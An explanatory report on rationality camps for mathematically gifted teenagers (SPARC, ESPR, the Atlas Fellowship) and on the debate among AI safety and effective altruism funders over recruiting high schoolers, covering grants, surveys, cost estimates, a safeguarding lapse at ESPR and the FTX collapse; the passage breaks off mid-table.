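# SPARC and the case for recruiting AI safety talent through rationality camps for teenagers

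## The first years: why AI safety funders paid for SPARC

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) is a free summer camp in California for high school students with exceptional mathematical ability. It has run every summer since 2012, and about 30 students attend each year for up to two weeks. From 2015 on, two organizations that worried about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence helped pay for it: the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

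Both hoped that some of the students would later work on problems the funders cared about. That hope came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many effective altruists also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. For many of them, this makes AI safety an obvious cause to fund. AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Few people did this work in the early 2010s, so donors took an interest in field-building, which is spending meant to increase the number and quality of people working on a problem. A camp for teenagers is a form of field-building that takes unusually long to produce results.

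### The camp and its organizers

*Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (Davey 2018) lists five founders of SPARC: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang. In 2016 Christiano was a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley and Steinhardt a graduate student in AI at Stanford. Zhang taught mathematics at Berkeley. Critch did research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the theory of safe AI. Salamon ran the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which she and Critch had helped found. CFAR is a nonprofit that holds workshops to train habits of judgment, such as estimating probabilities and noticing one's own biases. It was also SPARC's fiscal sponsor, so grants for the camp went to CFAR. Apart from Salamon, whose main job was CFAR, none of the founders took pay for SPARC.

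SPARC was linked to AI risk before its first camp. In June 2012 lukeprog, a writer for the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), posted *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, part of a series on ways to buy reductions in AI risk. The post listed SPARC as one option, at roughly $30,000. Lukeprog argued that young people are more open to radical ideas, have less career and status to protect, and are better at inventing new mathematics. The camp would have no classes on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), but it would draw talent "toward efficient altruism in general." Readers questioned the claim about age. One cited a 1988 review that put mathematicians' peak productivity around their late twenties or early thirties, which is about a decade after they would attend SPARC. The same reader then recalled an earlier post of their own citing studies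 in which middle-aged scientists did best.

Critch's *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop* set out three teaching objectives for the second camp. Students would learn mathematical tools for large decisions, such as basic machine learning or ways to compare charities; practice spotting cognitive biases, including in their own choice of career; and work on productivity and dealing with people. Evan Chen, a student in 2013 and 2014 and a counselor in 2015, recalled lessons on Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability given new evidence), posture, and why people avoid exercise. He also climbed trees in a class on expanding comfort zones. In *Things SPARC*, he credited the camp with perhaps a quarter of the life skills he regularly used, though in 2018 he added a warning that SPARC had changed direction substantially since 2015.

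Part of that change may have been more classes on AI. Davey reports over ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk across 2016 and 2017. Christiano taught "Irresponsible Futurism," and John Schulman, a member of OpenAI's founding team, taught "Optimization."

### What the funders hoped would follow

A theory of change is the chain of steps that should lead from a program to its intended result. Neither funder's grant documents lay one out for SPARC step by step, but they contain the pieces. Put in order, they give this reconstruction:

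1. Find students of exceptional ability while they are still in high school.
2. Expose them to new ideas, and to people who work on those ideas.
3. Keep contact with them afterwards through alumni events.
4. Some of them choose careers on the problems the funder cares about.
5. The work they do in those careers matters.

The steps multiply, so one weak step lowers the final result. The fourth step also depends on whether one counts the conversion rate or the counterfactual impact. The conversion rate is the share of participants who later work on the relevant problems, whatever the cause. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program. It can be far smaller, since a mathematically gifted teenager may well find AI safety alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 students attend and the camp raises each one's chance of a relevant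 career from 10 to 12 percent. On average, 3.6 of them would enter such careers, but only 0.6 would do so because of the camp. A funder might then apply a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which later work counts for less than work done now. For 17-year-old students, that could reduce the figure a good deal further.

SPARC could also have influence without anyone changing career. Christiano (2017) argued in *SPARC*, a short set of slides, that the organizers could pick out high school students with a significant probability of becoming top researchers, and that more thoughtful researchers would make technology more beneficial. On this view, a student who was going to build AI systems anyway might do it with more care. That is plausible but very hard to measure, because a count of alumni in AI safety jobs would not capture it.

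### The grants

FLI was the first AI safety funder to support SPARC. In 2015 it chose 37 teams from almost 300 applicants to share about $7 million over three years, with money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy (Tegmark, 2015, *And the winners are…*). SPARC's share was $88,050. The project summary, reproduced in *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt* (Kumar, 2016), states the AI motive more plainly than any other grant document. It promised classes on AI, correcting for biases and choosing a high-impact career, "including AI safety research as a primary consideration." Two classes would deal specifically with the effects of AI on society.

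Open Philanthropy's first grant, in May 2016, was much larger: $304,000 over two years, split into $137,000 and $167,000. SPARC's whole budget in 2015 had been about $90,000. That figure understates what it took to run the camp, because it leaves out the time of unpaid instructors, and much of the new money was for their time. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality* (2016) explains that the grant would help SPARC hire a full-time logistics manager, shared with CFAR, and pay for alumni events, travel and contingencies. It would also let SPARC, which had no reserve, use donations from corporate sponsors to build one. Steinhardt had told Open Philanthropy that without the grant SPARC could not afford its half of the manager's salary, and he would have to spend more of his own time raising money, perhaps without success.

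The first of the grant's six listed goals was to free up the instructors' time. Open Philanthropy thought several instructors did important work elsewhere, and any hour that Christiano or Steinhardt did not spend on bookings and reimbursements was available for that work. This benefit did not depend on the students, so the grant could have bought some research time even if the five-step chain had failed completely.

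The case for the camp itself rested on impressions. Open Philanthropy thought very highly of several instructors, had talked to contacts who knew the program, and could see from past students' backgrounds that SPARC attracted unusual talent. It was especially interested in the possibility that students would become more aware of effective altruism and of risks from advanced AI. It conceded that the program's short history and the students' age made its impact "difficult for us to assess," which was fair in 2016, when the oldest alumni were only a few years out of school. But its planned follow-up questions were strange, because none of them were about what the students went on to do. They covered who the logistics manager was, who managed that person and how well, what SPARC had got done as a result, how much time the instructors had saved, and how corporate fundraising had gone.

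Open Philanthropy's main reservation was about CFAR, which would employ and supervise the new logistics manager. The same year, it gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years, even though it judged CFAR's management and operations "below the standards that we normally expect from our grantees." That grant covered CFAR's half of the manager's salary, so in practice Open Philanthropy paid the whole salary.

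The people vouching for one another also belonged to a small circle, so their good opinions were not independent, though they could still be right. Open Philanthropy believed that CFAR's workshops had played a significant role in the founding of FLI. FLI then funded SPARC, partly with Open Philanthropy's money, and two of CFAR's cofounders helped run the camp.

Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* (2018) and Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* (2022) record two renewals, each bigger than the grant before.

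| Award | Funder | Amount | What the students might gain or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $88,050 over three years | Become safety-conscious AI researchers; consider AI safety research as a career |
| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $304,000 over two years | Greater awareness of effective altruism and its issues, including AI risk |
| January 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $560,000 over two years | Greater awareness of effective altruism and its issues |
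| August 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $700,000 over two years | Work on projects and pursue ideas related to effective altruism and longtermism |

The 2018 wording is nearly the same as that of 2016, but without AI. This is weak evidence of a change in Open Philanthropy's reasons, since it referred readers back to the 2016 page for them. The change in 2022 looks more real. A two-week camp can raise awareness by itself, but working on projects belongs to the fourth step of the chain, years later, and can be checked. By 2022 the first students had been out of high school for most of a decade, but Open Philanthropy published no figures on their careers in either renewal notice. Its last grant to the camp, in 2024, was an exit grant, which gives a recipient time to adjust before a funder leaves.

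### How SPARC described itself

SPARC's organizers usually described its purpose as broader than recruiting people into AI safety. Critch's *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) Fundraising*, written around 2015, starts from the observation that mathematically talented young people often never apply their analytical skills to their own lives or to the world. Critch named AI safety as one area that needed such people. As evidence that the camp was working, he cited alumni who had formed or joined groups at Harvard and MIT concerned with effective altruism and the future of humanity. He gave no numbers, and students who arrived at Harvard with those interests would have found such groups easily without SPARC.

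Zhang, by then the director, told Davey in 2018 that the instructors talked a lot about effective altruism but "we don't push the students to become EA." The official aim was to produce future leaders in any field, such as medicine or law. SPARC's website in 2026 mentions neither effective altruism nor AI safety. It describes SPARC as a free way for gifted teenagers to improve their quantitative thinking and apply it in the real world. The organizers were more specific that year on the crowdfunding site Manifund, where the readers are potential donors. Manifund's *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 SPARC* lists AI literacy, "more safety oriented," among the subjects, along with AI safety classes by staff who had worked at organizations that train people for the field.

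These accounts can all be true. An instructor can introduce students to a career without pressing them to pursue it. But a parent reading the website would learn less about why funders had paid for the camp than someone reading the grant pages.

### Early talent and the worth of the work

There is good evidence for the first step, finding ability early. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for high school students, between 1981 and 2000. They matched the names to doctorates, publications, citations and prizes, then estimated how each outcome varied with Olympiad score among students from the same country and year. Each extra point, out of a possible 42, was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6 percent more publications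 and 4.3 percent more citations. Points on the hardest problems were the most predictive. Gold medalists who went on to a mathematics doctorate were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as doctoral graduates of the top ten departments.

A later paper, *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024), covers a wider set of five science Olympiads. It found that one in 56 gold medalists from the mathematical Olympiad went on to win a major scientific prize, compared with one in 862 undergraduate alumni of Caltech, the most successful of the ten leading universities it compared.

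So a camp that recruits from the top of the competition rankings is very likely getting some future top researchers. SPARC recruits somewhat more broadly than the Olympiad teams, and the odds for its average student are presumably lower. The studies do not show that anything done to such students at 16 changes what they do at 30. Agarwal and Gaule could not test directly whether a high score itself helps a career, for instance by building confidence or helping students get into better schools. Their main outcomes are in mathematics, and only about 22 percent of their participants earned a doctorate in the field. Talented students also do not necessarily prefer to work on safety. The pool that might supply AI safety researchers also supplies the people who build AI systems. Agarwal and colleagues mention that three members of OpenAI's founding team, including Schulman, had been Olympiad participants.

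None of this answers an objection that one reader made to the 2012 post. The reader wrote that established mathematics camps already had good teachers and long experience, and asked why not let them do the teaching and recruit the students when they were a little older. Recruiters can still look up a strong Olympiad record from age 17 when the student is 21, so the predictive evidence supports recruiting from this group but is little help in deciding when to do it.

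The last step, whether the eventual work matters, is harder to test. One of the few documented attempts concerns a program for older people, a fellowship CFAR ran in the summer of 2015 for people with strong mathematical backgrounds. It appears to have recruited researchers for MIRI, and when Open Philanthropy decided on its 2016 grant to CFAR, it guessed that this recruiting might be quite valuable. By the time it wrote up the grant, it had finished a separate evaluation of MIRI and had "a substantially lower estimate of the value of this activity," though it was still quite unsure. The estimate fell because Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI had changed, even though the recruits and their jobs were the same.

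SPARC is more exposed to this kind of revision because so much time passes between the camp and the career. A funder that pays to interest a 16-year-old in a problem is betting that its view of the problem will still hold ten years later. A broad curriculum reduces this risk somewhat, since students who have learned to weigh evidence can change direction when the evidence changes. It also makes them less likely to end up in the careers the funder first hoped for.

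### EuroSPARC and ESPR

The 2016 grant to CFAR set aside $120,000 for a European version of the camp. EuroSPARC was to bring roughly 20 students and 10 instructors together for eight days, free of charge, and Open Philanthropy thought it unlikely to happen that year without the money. The pilot cost more than SPARC had in 2015, despite being shorter and having fewer students, partly because its instructors were to be paid. CFAR was open about the camp's purpose, at least to effective altruists. In a post on their main online forum, *Four free CFAR programs on applied rationality and AI safety*, it invited mathematically talented high schoolers from anywhere in the world to Oxford that July and described the camp as one of four programs "in various ways intended to help with EA/xrisk."

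Open Philanthropy set out to learn whether EuroSPARC drew a good group, whether the students enjoyed it and whether SPARC's instructors thought it had gone well. The next year the camp was renamed the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), and Open Philanthropy granted it $340,000 over two years for a two-week program with about 40 students aged 16 to 19. Open Philanthropy said it expected ESPR to "orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact." Davey describes ESPR as explicitly focused on AI risk. *ESPR 2018 Applications Are Open* (2018), an announcement from the organizers, describes a broader program, with sessions on programming, decision theory, motivation and global health. Its writer had been a student at the 2016 pilot and was helping to run the camp for the second year. According to ESPR's *FAQ*, a new director took over in 2019 and operations moved to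 a separate organization in the Czech Republic.

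## 2018 to 2021: the dispute over recruiting before university

SPARC and ESPR each taught a few dozen carefully chosen students for a week or two. Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC), by contrast, taught the ideas of effective altruism (EA) to whole school classes, often for little more than an hour. When SHIC stopped in 2019, many effective altruists took its results as a reason not to do outreach to high school students. It was much less clear whether that reasoning also applied to a camp like SPARC.

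### SHIC and the school workshops

SHIC began in 2016 and first tried to work through student leaders and sympathetic teachers. In January 2018 it started sending its own instructors into schools, mostly around Vancouver. Bullock and Low reported in *SHIC Will Suspend Outreach Operations* that 2,580 people at 40 institutions took part in 106 workshops that year. About 56 percent attended a single session of about 80 minutes, and the rest attended several sessions, typically three. The single session opened with a game in which students compared three or four charities and chose one to receive a donation. It then covered the main ideas of effective altruism, usually without using the name.

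Teachers liked the workshops, and a quarter of the schools that SHIC contacted booked one, which was more than SHIC had expected. Surveys before and after the workshops showed small but significant shifts in students' knowledge, attitudes and values, though some students may have given the answers they thought their visitors wanted. SHIC could not tell whether the shifts lasted, because only 37 of the 388 students it emailed three months later started the follow-up survey.

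SHIC mainly wanted students to come back for more, and almost none did. It sent 508 invitations to advanced workshops in the city. Seventeen students expressed interest, five came to the first workshop in November, and two returned in December. Bullock and Low suspected that students were short of time, hard to reach by email, and less interested than they had seemed in class. Both still thought educational outreach could work. But missing its main target made it harder for SHIC to persuade donors to fund it, and its parent organization had other uses for the staff.

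In May 2019 Low published a compilation of reports on SHIC and similar efforts in several countries. Brenton Mayer, of the career advice group 80,000 Hours, added up the results and found that more than five years of full-time work had led three students to join a university group or change career when they would not otherwise have done so. Another 10 to 20 had cut down on meat or started fundraisers for recommended charities. Mayer thought this compared poorly with running a university group.

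Hardly anyone had followed the students for long, so Mayer could only count the effects that someone happened to notice. Bullock gave this problem more weight than Mayer did. He argued that SHIC stopped because it could not see its impact, and that any program that has to justify itself with short-term evidence will probably fail whether or not it works. He has a point about career choices, which a survey after three months cannot capture. But the advanced workshops were a fair test of whether a short visit left teenagers curious enough to give up part of a weekend, and it mostly did not.

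None of this tested SPARC, as the contributors knew. Low thought that outreach might work if a program could attract highly promising students and keep them for longer. Mayer wanted to know what SPARC's data showed and said that a lot of success there would make him more favorable to very targeted outreach.

### The case for trying again

AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris took up this line of thought in *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* (2020). Shlegeris credited many of the points to Claire Zabel, who led grantmaking in this area at Open Philanthropy, SPARC's main funder, so the post also gives some indication of the funder's thinking.

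Shlegeris argued that people had blamed the students' age for failures caused by the school programs' methods. The programs were short and selected students on little besides age. Showing a few videos to a few hundred random university students would probably have disappointing results too. The successful university groups were at top universities, where they could recruit from thousands of students already selected by admissions offices. Shlegeris therefore thought the fair comparison was between those groups and SPARC or ESPR, and knew "a decent number" of alumni of the two camps who had gone on to work on the causes that effective altruists rank highest.

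The first half of this argument is convincing, since SHIC's turnout is poor evidence about a two-week camp for Olympiad students. But that does not show that SPARC works. For that, Shlegeris relied only on personal acquaintance, with no count of alumni and no estimate of what they would have done without the camp.

Shlegeris also listed reasons why younger students might be better recruits. They have more free time, fewer groups compete for their attention, and they can practice good habits of thought for longer. He wrote that younger people might also be easier to "convert" because they have lower standards for whether someone is knowledgeable or interesting. Several readers disliked the word "convert," and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said he tried instead to give people information that would help them decide for themselves.

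### Objections and replies

Peter Hurford, a co-founder of the research group Rethink Priorities, had thought a good deal about SHIC. He worried most about the years after the program, because a high school student could lose interest during university, before doing any relevant work. Todd agreed, and added that a university student can act on advice soon, such as by taking a job at an EA organization. Jessica McCurdy, who had helped run Yale's EA group, suggested that camps should encourage students to join their university's group or start one. That would help, and SPARC's alumni events had a similar purpose. But camps would then depend on the groups that critics wanted to fund instead, and would have to share the credit with them.

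Todd's other main doubt was whether effective altruists had much to tell a 17-year-old. He thought sensible advice, such as going to a good university and studying something quantitative, was already widely known, whereas an adult could do over 100 times more good by choosing the right cause or charity. Jack Malde offered less obvious advice, such as considering economics or recognising that one more doctor may add little. Todd agreed that this was useful, but saw more promise in giving people extra years to think about which problems matter. Hurford also saw a practical benefit, since a student who hears the ideas before university can choose a degree and internships with them in mind.

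Neel Nanda, who later became an AI safety researcher, found recruiting at school more ethically questionable than recruiting at university, because younger students are more impressionable. He held this view although he first went to ESPR at 17 and thought it had greatly increased the good he could expect to do. He also knew others who had quite negative experiences. An anonymous commenter replied that someone will influence teenagers in any case, so effective altruists might as well do it carefully. Nanda answered that teenagers are not normally influenced so strongly and deliberately toward any set of ideas. His answer is stronger than it may look, because a free residential camp run by impressive adults is very different from the ordinary influence of school and friends.

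Impressionable students also make a program hard to evaluate. Hurford noted that good students often try hard to please authority figures and may enthusiastically endorse views they do not hold very strongly. Feedback collected soon after a camp could therefore be very positive without predicting the students' careers.

ESPR's own staff disagreed about the camp's purpose, according to Shen's *Unofficial ESPR Post-mortem* of the 2017 camp. Shen, who had been a student in 2016, wanted ESPR to produce people motivated to work on effective altruism and rationality. Other staff wanted a more playful camp where students could explore. Because the mission statement was vague, they argued about this during the camp rather than before it. Shen came to agree with much of the criticism, and ended up wanting students to think altruistically, with effectiveness and rationality as "merely nice-to-haves."

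The post also didn't discuss how parents might react. The commenter tamgent pointed out that teenagers might give away their pocket money or change their career plans, and that angry parents could then campaign in public. The parents of a 21-year-old have much less standing to do so. Tamgent thought organizers could reduce this risk, and knew of an EA club at a specialist mathematics school in Britain that seemed to be going well. Low had found very little controversy over the school programs. That is only mildly reassuring about camps, since parents have little reason to object to a visitor who spends 80 minutes on charity comparisons.

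Shlegeris himself warned that students might lose intellectual breadth. Some people who discover effective altruism stop doing mathematics for fun because they feel they should be learning about AI safety, and he feared that those who did so very young would become worse thinkers. In response, McCurdy proposed that the program teach the value of outside interests. ESPR had already done something like this in 2017, offering classes on cryptocurrencies and salsa dancing alongside machine learning. But Shen thought the variety made it harder for students to say what they had learned.

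In *Joey's quick takes*, Joey later objected to recruiting anyone under 20, partly because it felt like "targeting the young/naive" when the ideas ought to be good enough to persuade adults.

### The safeguarding failure at ESPR

Shlegeris mentioned the risk of abuse in one line, as something that might happen if more organizations ran in-person programs. Matthew van der Merwe replied that one of the two camps in the post had already failed to protect its students.

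In September 2018 several people publicly accused a man in CFAR's community of serious abuse. CFAR banned him while it reconsidered an earlier recommendation that no ban was necessary, and made the ban permanent in November. In March 2019 it published a longer account of its mistakes. The copy in CFAR's *Updates Archive* opens by calling the allegations credible. CFAR had let the man assist at ESPR, a decision it called "particularly unwise" in the passage that van der Merwe quoted. He had invited a student who was a minor to leave the camp early and go with him to Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. He had first persuaded a CFAR staff member to ask the camp director for permission. Several other staff members stepped in to prevent the trip, but by then the student had already decided not to go. CFAR did not believe that any students were harmed.

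Van der Merwe called this "a terrible track record," and wanted strong assurance that the organizers had learned from it before anyone did more outreach of this kind. CFAR had promised new policies and other changes in its *January Newsletter* (2019). But its *August Newsletter* announced that ESPR had left CFAR that same year, so reforms at CFAR would not automatically have protected ESPR's students.

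The case also points to a problem with Shlegeris's argument. He wanted programs that lasted for weeks and helped students connect with others who shared their interests. Those features may well make a camp more persuasive than a school visit, but they also give adults far more access to minors. The community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the wider movement, thought school outreach might be very promising but warned of risks that are rarer with adults. CEA (2021) asked, but did not require, anyone running or planning such a program to tell the team. Interest in these programs was growing at the time, and the Atlas Fellowship opened shortly afterward.

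### Two surveys of people who stayed

As evidence for starting early, Shlegeris cited a show of hands he took at a workshop for newer longtermists, where about two-thirds said they had heard of effective altruism before they turned 18. Todd doubted that the group was typical and pointed to the 2019 EA Survey, which asked people in the movement to rate their own engagement on a five-point scale. Among those who gave themselves the top score, the median age at first hearing of effective altruism was 22.

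Engagement was highest among people who had become involved at about 20. David Moss, who analyzed the data, split the respondents by the year in which they had first heard of effective altruism, and found no group with a younger peak. Todd at first said that people who had joined at 18 were about as engaged as people who had joined at 40. In June 2021 he corrected this, after Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy rechecked the data. People who had joined at 18 were substantially more engaged than those who had joined at 40, and so were people who had joined between 15 and 17. Todd counted this in favor of reaching people young. Moss then gave finer comparisons:

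| Age when the person joined | Closest match in engagement |
|---|---|
| 18 or 19 | People who joined at 21 |
| 17 | People who joined at 22 or 23 |
| 15 or 16 | People who joined in their mid-to-late twenties or thirties, with wide margins of error |

The corrected figures are more favorable to early recruiting than Todd's first version, but they do not show that recruiting at 16 is better than recruiting at 20. Fewer than 5 percent of respondents had first heard of effective altruism before 18. This reflects where the movement had recruited more than how teenagers respond, since few people had tried to reach them.

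Open Philanthropy ran a very different survey between September and November 2020. It invited people whom its staff or advisers expected to have especially valuable careers and mostly already knew, and 217 responded. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, they had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20 on average, and 9 percent had by 16. On average, they said 16 would have been the best age for them personally to hear of these ideas. Many wished they had known about them before choosing what to study at university.

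The figure of 16 is less precise than it looks, because respondents answered in their own words and Rose converted their answers to numbers. He counted "in high school" as 16 and "the earlier the better" as 12, a choice he called arbitrary. In its write-up, Open Philanthropy warned that people may want to look like ideal effective altruists, or may remember their younger selves as more sympathetic to effective altruism than they were. Rose still found the answers a meaningful reason to think better of high school outreach. Only five respondents wished they had heard later, and three of them had been 18 or younger when they first heard.

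Both surveys reached hardly anyone who had left. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people join at 16 and 100 at 20, and that five years later 10 of the first group remain and 40 of the second. If those who remain are equally keen, a survey of them will show no difference between the two ages, even though recruiting at 20 kept four times as many people. Rose acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's data came mainly from "success stories." Answers to the question about the best age may also mislead, because someone who took to the ideas at 20 can easily imagine taking to them at 16, when they might actually have found them strange and never looked again. The survey's respondents reported negative feelings and effects more often for organizations and writings associated with the rationality movement than for others, which is a warning for rationality camps, although some of these organizations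 and writings had also done them a lot of good overall.

### What one more recruit might cost

A funder choosing between a camp and a university group needs to know what each pays for one additional person in the field. For a camp, a simple estimate is:

cost per added entrant = C / (q × dᵗ)

Here C is the cost of one place, q is the share of students who enter the field because of the camp, d is the yearly discount factor, and t is the number of extra years the funder must wait. A 10 percent discount rate makes d equal to 0.9.

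EuroSPARC's $120,000 for roughly 20 students gives a C of about $6,000 a place. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, that included travel and an allowance for unexpected costs. The grant ESPR received the next year works out at about $4,250 a place, if it paid for the whole camp. We can set t at four years, the gap between a high school student and a university student at the same stage. Nobody knew q, so the three values below are illustrative.

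| Share who enter because of the camp (q) | Cost per added entrant | Cost after four extra years at a 10 percent discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $600,000 | about $914,000 |
| 10 percent | $60,000 | about $91,000 |
| One third | $18,000 | about $27,000 |

The wait raises the cost by about half. Shlegeris did the same calculation and thought it plausible that high school students were 35 percent cheaper to recruit, which would roughly cancel the effect, but he gave no figures to support this. Someone who thinks AI safety work is much more urgent now than it will be later should use a higher discount rate. At 20 percent a year, the middle case rises to about $146,000. Even so, the delay matters much less than q, which changes the result by a factor of more than 30.

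The lowest and highest values of q come from guesses in the thread. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, could not think of anyone in Britain or the rest of Europe who had come through SPARC, EuroSPARC or SHIC and now worked full-time on effective altruism. He suggested a conversion rate below 1 percent. Owen Cotton-Barratt knew of at least a couple of such people at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center in Oxford. Jan Kulveit, by then ESPR's director, added that four years after the first camp, most of its students should still be at university. Carey accepted that ESPR was hard to judge so soon, but said SPARC had been running for about eight years and asked for American data, which nobody in the thread provided.

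Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded the research group Epoch AI, gave the high guess. He had looked at the results of similar programs and was excited about the career paths of one in three participants. He warned that this judgment was subjective, that he had an incentive to be optimistic, and that he did not know how much the programs had contributed to those careers.

Both guesses are conversion rates, not estimates of q. If a third of students have promising careers and most would have had them anyway, the true cost is far above $18,000. Shen reported that about 17 percent of the 2017 students, or roughly six, seemed to have gained a lot in effective altruism or rationality, but that most of those who turned out well had known the ideas before the camp. The camp could still have influenced those students, since Shen had also known the ideas beforehand and reported getting more involved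 because of the 2016 camp. Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff might have separated the camp's effect from that of prior exposure, but no one had done this.

Sevilla thought the conversion rate was the wrong focus, because a few exceptional people usually account for most of a program's impact. The formula treats every entrant as equal, so it would undervalue a camp that changed the career of one outstanding researcher. This is a serious argument for SPARC, which selects strongly for talent. But relying on a few exceptional people also makes the camp harder to evaluate, since one outstanding alumnus in a group of 30 may be luck, and someone that able is among the most likely to have succeeded without the camp.

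Kulveit went further, saying that ESPR had changed and was not trying to maximize anything like a conversion rate. A camp whose main aim is to teach students to think better can succeed even if none of them go into AI safety. A funder paying for AI safety researchers would still want to know how many students entered the field.

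## 2021 to 2024: the Atlas Fellowship and Leaf try larger and cheaper programs

Two new programs soon went back to recruiting students before university. The Atlas Fellowship opened in California in 2022 and offered each student $50,000 and a free summer program. Leaf began in Britain in 2021 with a small residential course, and by 2024 it was teaching hundreds of teenagers online for £250 or less each.

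### What Atlas took from SPARC

Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and Sydney Von Arx started Atlas. Vollmer had previously run EA Funds, which distributes donations within effective altruism, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to his forum profile under the name Jonas V. In *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2022), the founders offered about 100 places to students aged 14 to 19 from anywhere in the world. Marginal Revolution, a popular economics blog, passed the offer on to readers well outside effective altruism in *For high schoolers* (2022).

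Much of the Atlas program's design resembled SPARC's. Atlas chose students largely for ability. The website that now carries Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023) lists Olympiad medals, original research and an SAT score of at least 1500 among the signs of ability. Students typically spent 11 days together in groups of 20 to 30. Core classes covered careful reasoning, markets and mathematical modeling, and electives included machine learning, game theory and the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work). The application also asked students to analyze an essay on AI risk.

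Atlas wanted curiosity, initiative and a willingness to change one's mind as well as mathematical talent. One application question was whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy our food or our music. Atlas paid $500 to anyone who nominated a student who got in. One reader of *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* worried that this would produce glowing references for weak candidates, but others explained that nominations served only to publicize the program and didn't affect admissions. Fellows could spend the scholarship on tuition, tutoring, equipment or travel to conferences, and could apply to a separate Atlas Fund for money to start projects and companies. SPARC had stayed at about 30 students a year for a decade, while Vollmer hoped to reach hundreds.

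The program's staff and its main funder described the aim differently. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to help students pursue "highly impactful careers," as part of its work to build the community that tries to reduce global catastrophic risks. Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship* describes the same grant as growing the community that works on the long-run future. But the second year's announcement, also called *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, says that the staff selected for "rationality, intelligence, and agency," not for agreement with their values, and that they had not designed the program to change career plans. This partly answers the worry about impressionable teenagers, but it also makes the program harder for a funder to judge, because the staff were not aiming for the career outcomes the grant was meant to support.

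### Two summers of results

In 2022 Atlas ran five programs, four in Berkeley and one near Oxford, for 111 fellows from 18 countries. Cause IQ's *Atlas Fellowship*, which summarizes that year's tax filing, puts attendance at 106. For 2023 Atlas cut the scholarship from $50,000 to $10,000. Intellispect's *Atlas Fellowship*, which summarizes the next filing, reports that 99 fellows received scholarships and 88 students came to three programs in Berkeley. Another 134 finalists received smaller awards.

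The only published results come from surveys of the 2022 fellows. More than 80 percent responded, and they rated the program 9 out of 10, both immediately afterward and several months later. The median fellow reported using techniques, such as revising a probability, about once a week, up from about once a month before the program. The 2023 announcement also reports a staff member's impression that the program had been fairly transformative for about 30 percent of fellows, some of whom had sped up their learning about AI safety. One fellow credited Atlas with inspiring work on a proposal for an international AI verification agency.

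These are good signs about the teaching, but Atlas had no comparison group and published nothing on what fellows went on to study or do. The closing letter mentions a thorough evaluation of the program's impact, which does not appear to be public.

### Funding and the collapse of FTX

Open Philanthropy's *Atlas Fellowship* lists three grants. The first, for $5 million in March 2022, went through the Centre for Effective Altruism. The second, for $1.8 million in December 2022, and the third, for $2 million in 2023, were for general support. In its notice of the second grant, Open Philanthropy described Atlas as doing applied research on how to develop "large-scale talent search and scholarship programs." EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* records a further $5 million from the FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grantmaker that depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

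FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was later convicted of fraud. Fortune (2022) reported that the Future Fund's team said it expected the fund to be unable to honor many of its grants. By then, at least half of the Atlas grant had been paid to the American arm of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. In late 2023, Habryka pointed in *Habryka's quick takes* to a settlement under which that arm would return all the money it had received from FTX in 2022. A commenter who had read the court papers found that the total included $2.5 million for Atlas, and another comment said that Atlas would have no shortfall as a result.

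*FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reports that FTX asked a bankruptcy judge to approve the repayment of more than $22.5 million. The following month, Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* that its American and British arms had together repaid $26,786,503. All of it was either FTX's own money or money another donor had agreed to put toward the settlement.

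It is unclear what happened to the other $2.5 million. Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofits' tax filings, shows that Atlas received $13.2 million in contributions from 2022 to 2024. At most $8.8 million of this came from Open Philanthropy's three grants, so at least $4.4 million came from elsewhere. This is consistent with FTX having paid most of its grant, but the filings withhold donors' names, so the money could have come from someone else. If Atlas did receive the remaining $2.5 million and didn't return it, it probably won't have to now. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, the deadline for suing grantees passed in November 2024, except where a grantee had agreed to extend it.

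### The dispute over the scholarships

In February 2023 a former SPARC student asked on the EA Forum why high schoolers needed $50,000 each. Atlas had turned the writer down, but several of the writer's friends were fellows. The post added up what Atlas had promised to give away:

| Award | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 100 at $50,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Fellows in Atlas India | 20 at $12,000 | $240,000 |
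| Finalists | 500 at $1,000 | $500,000 |
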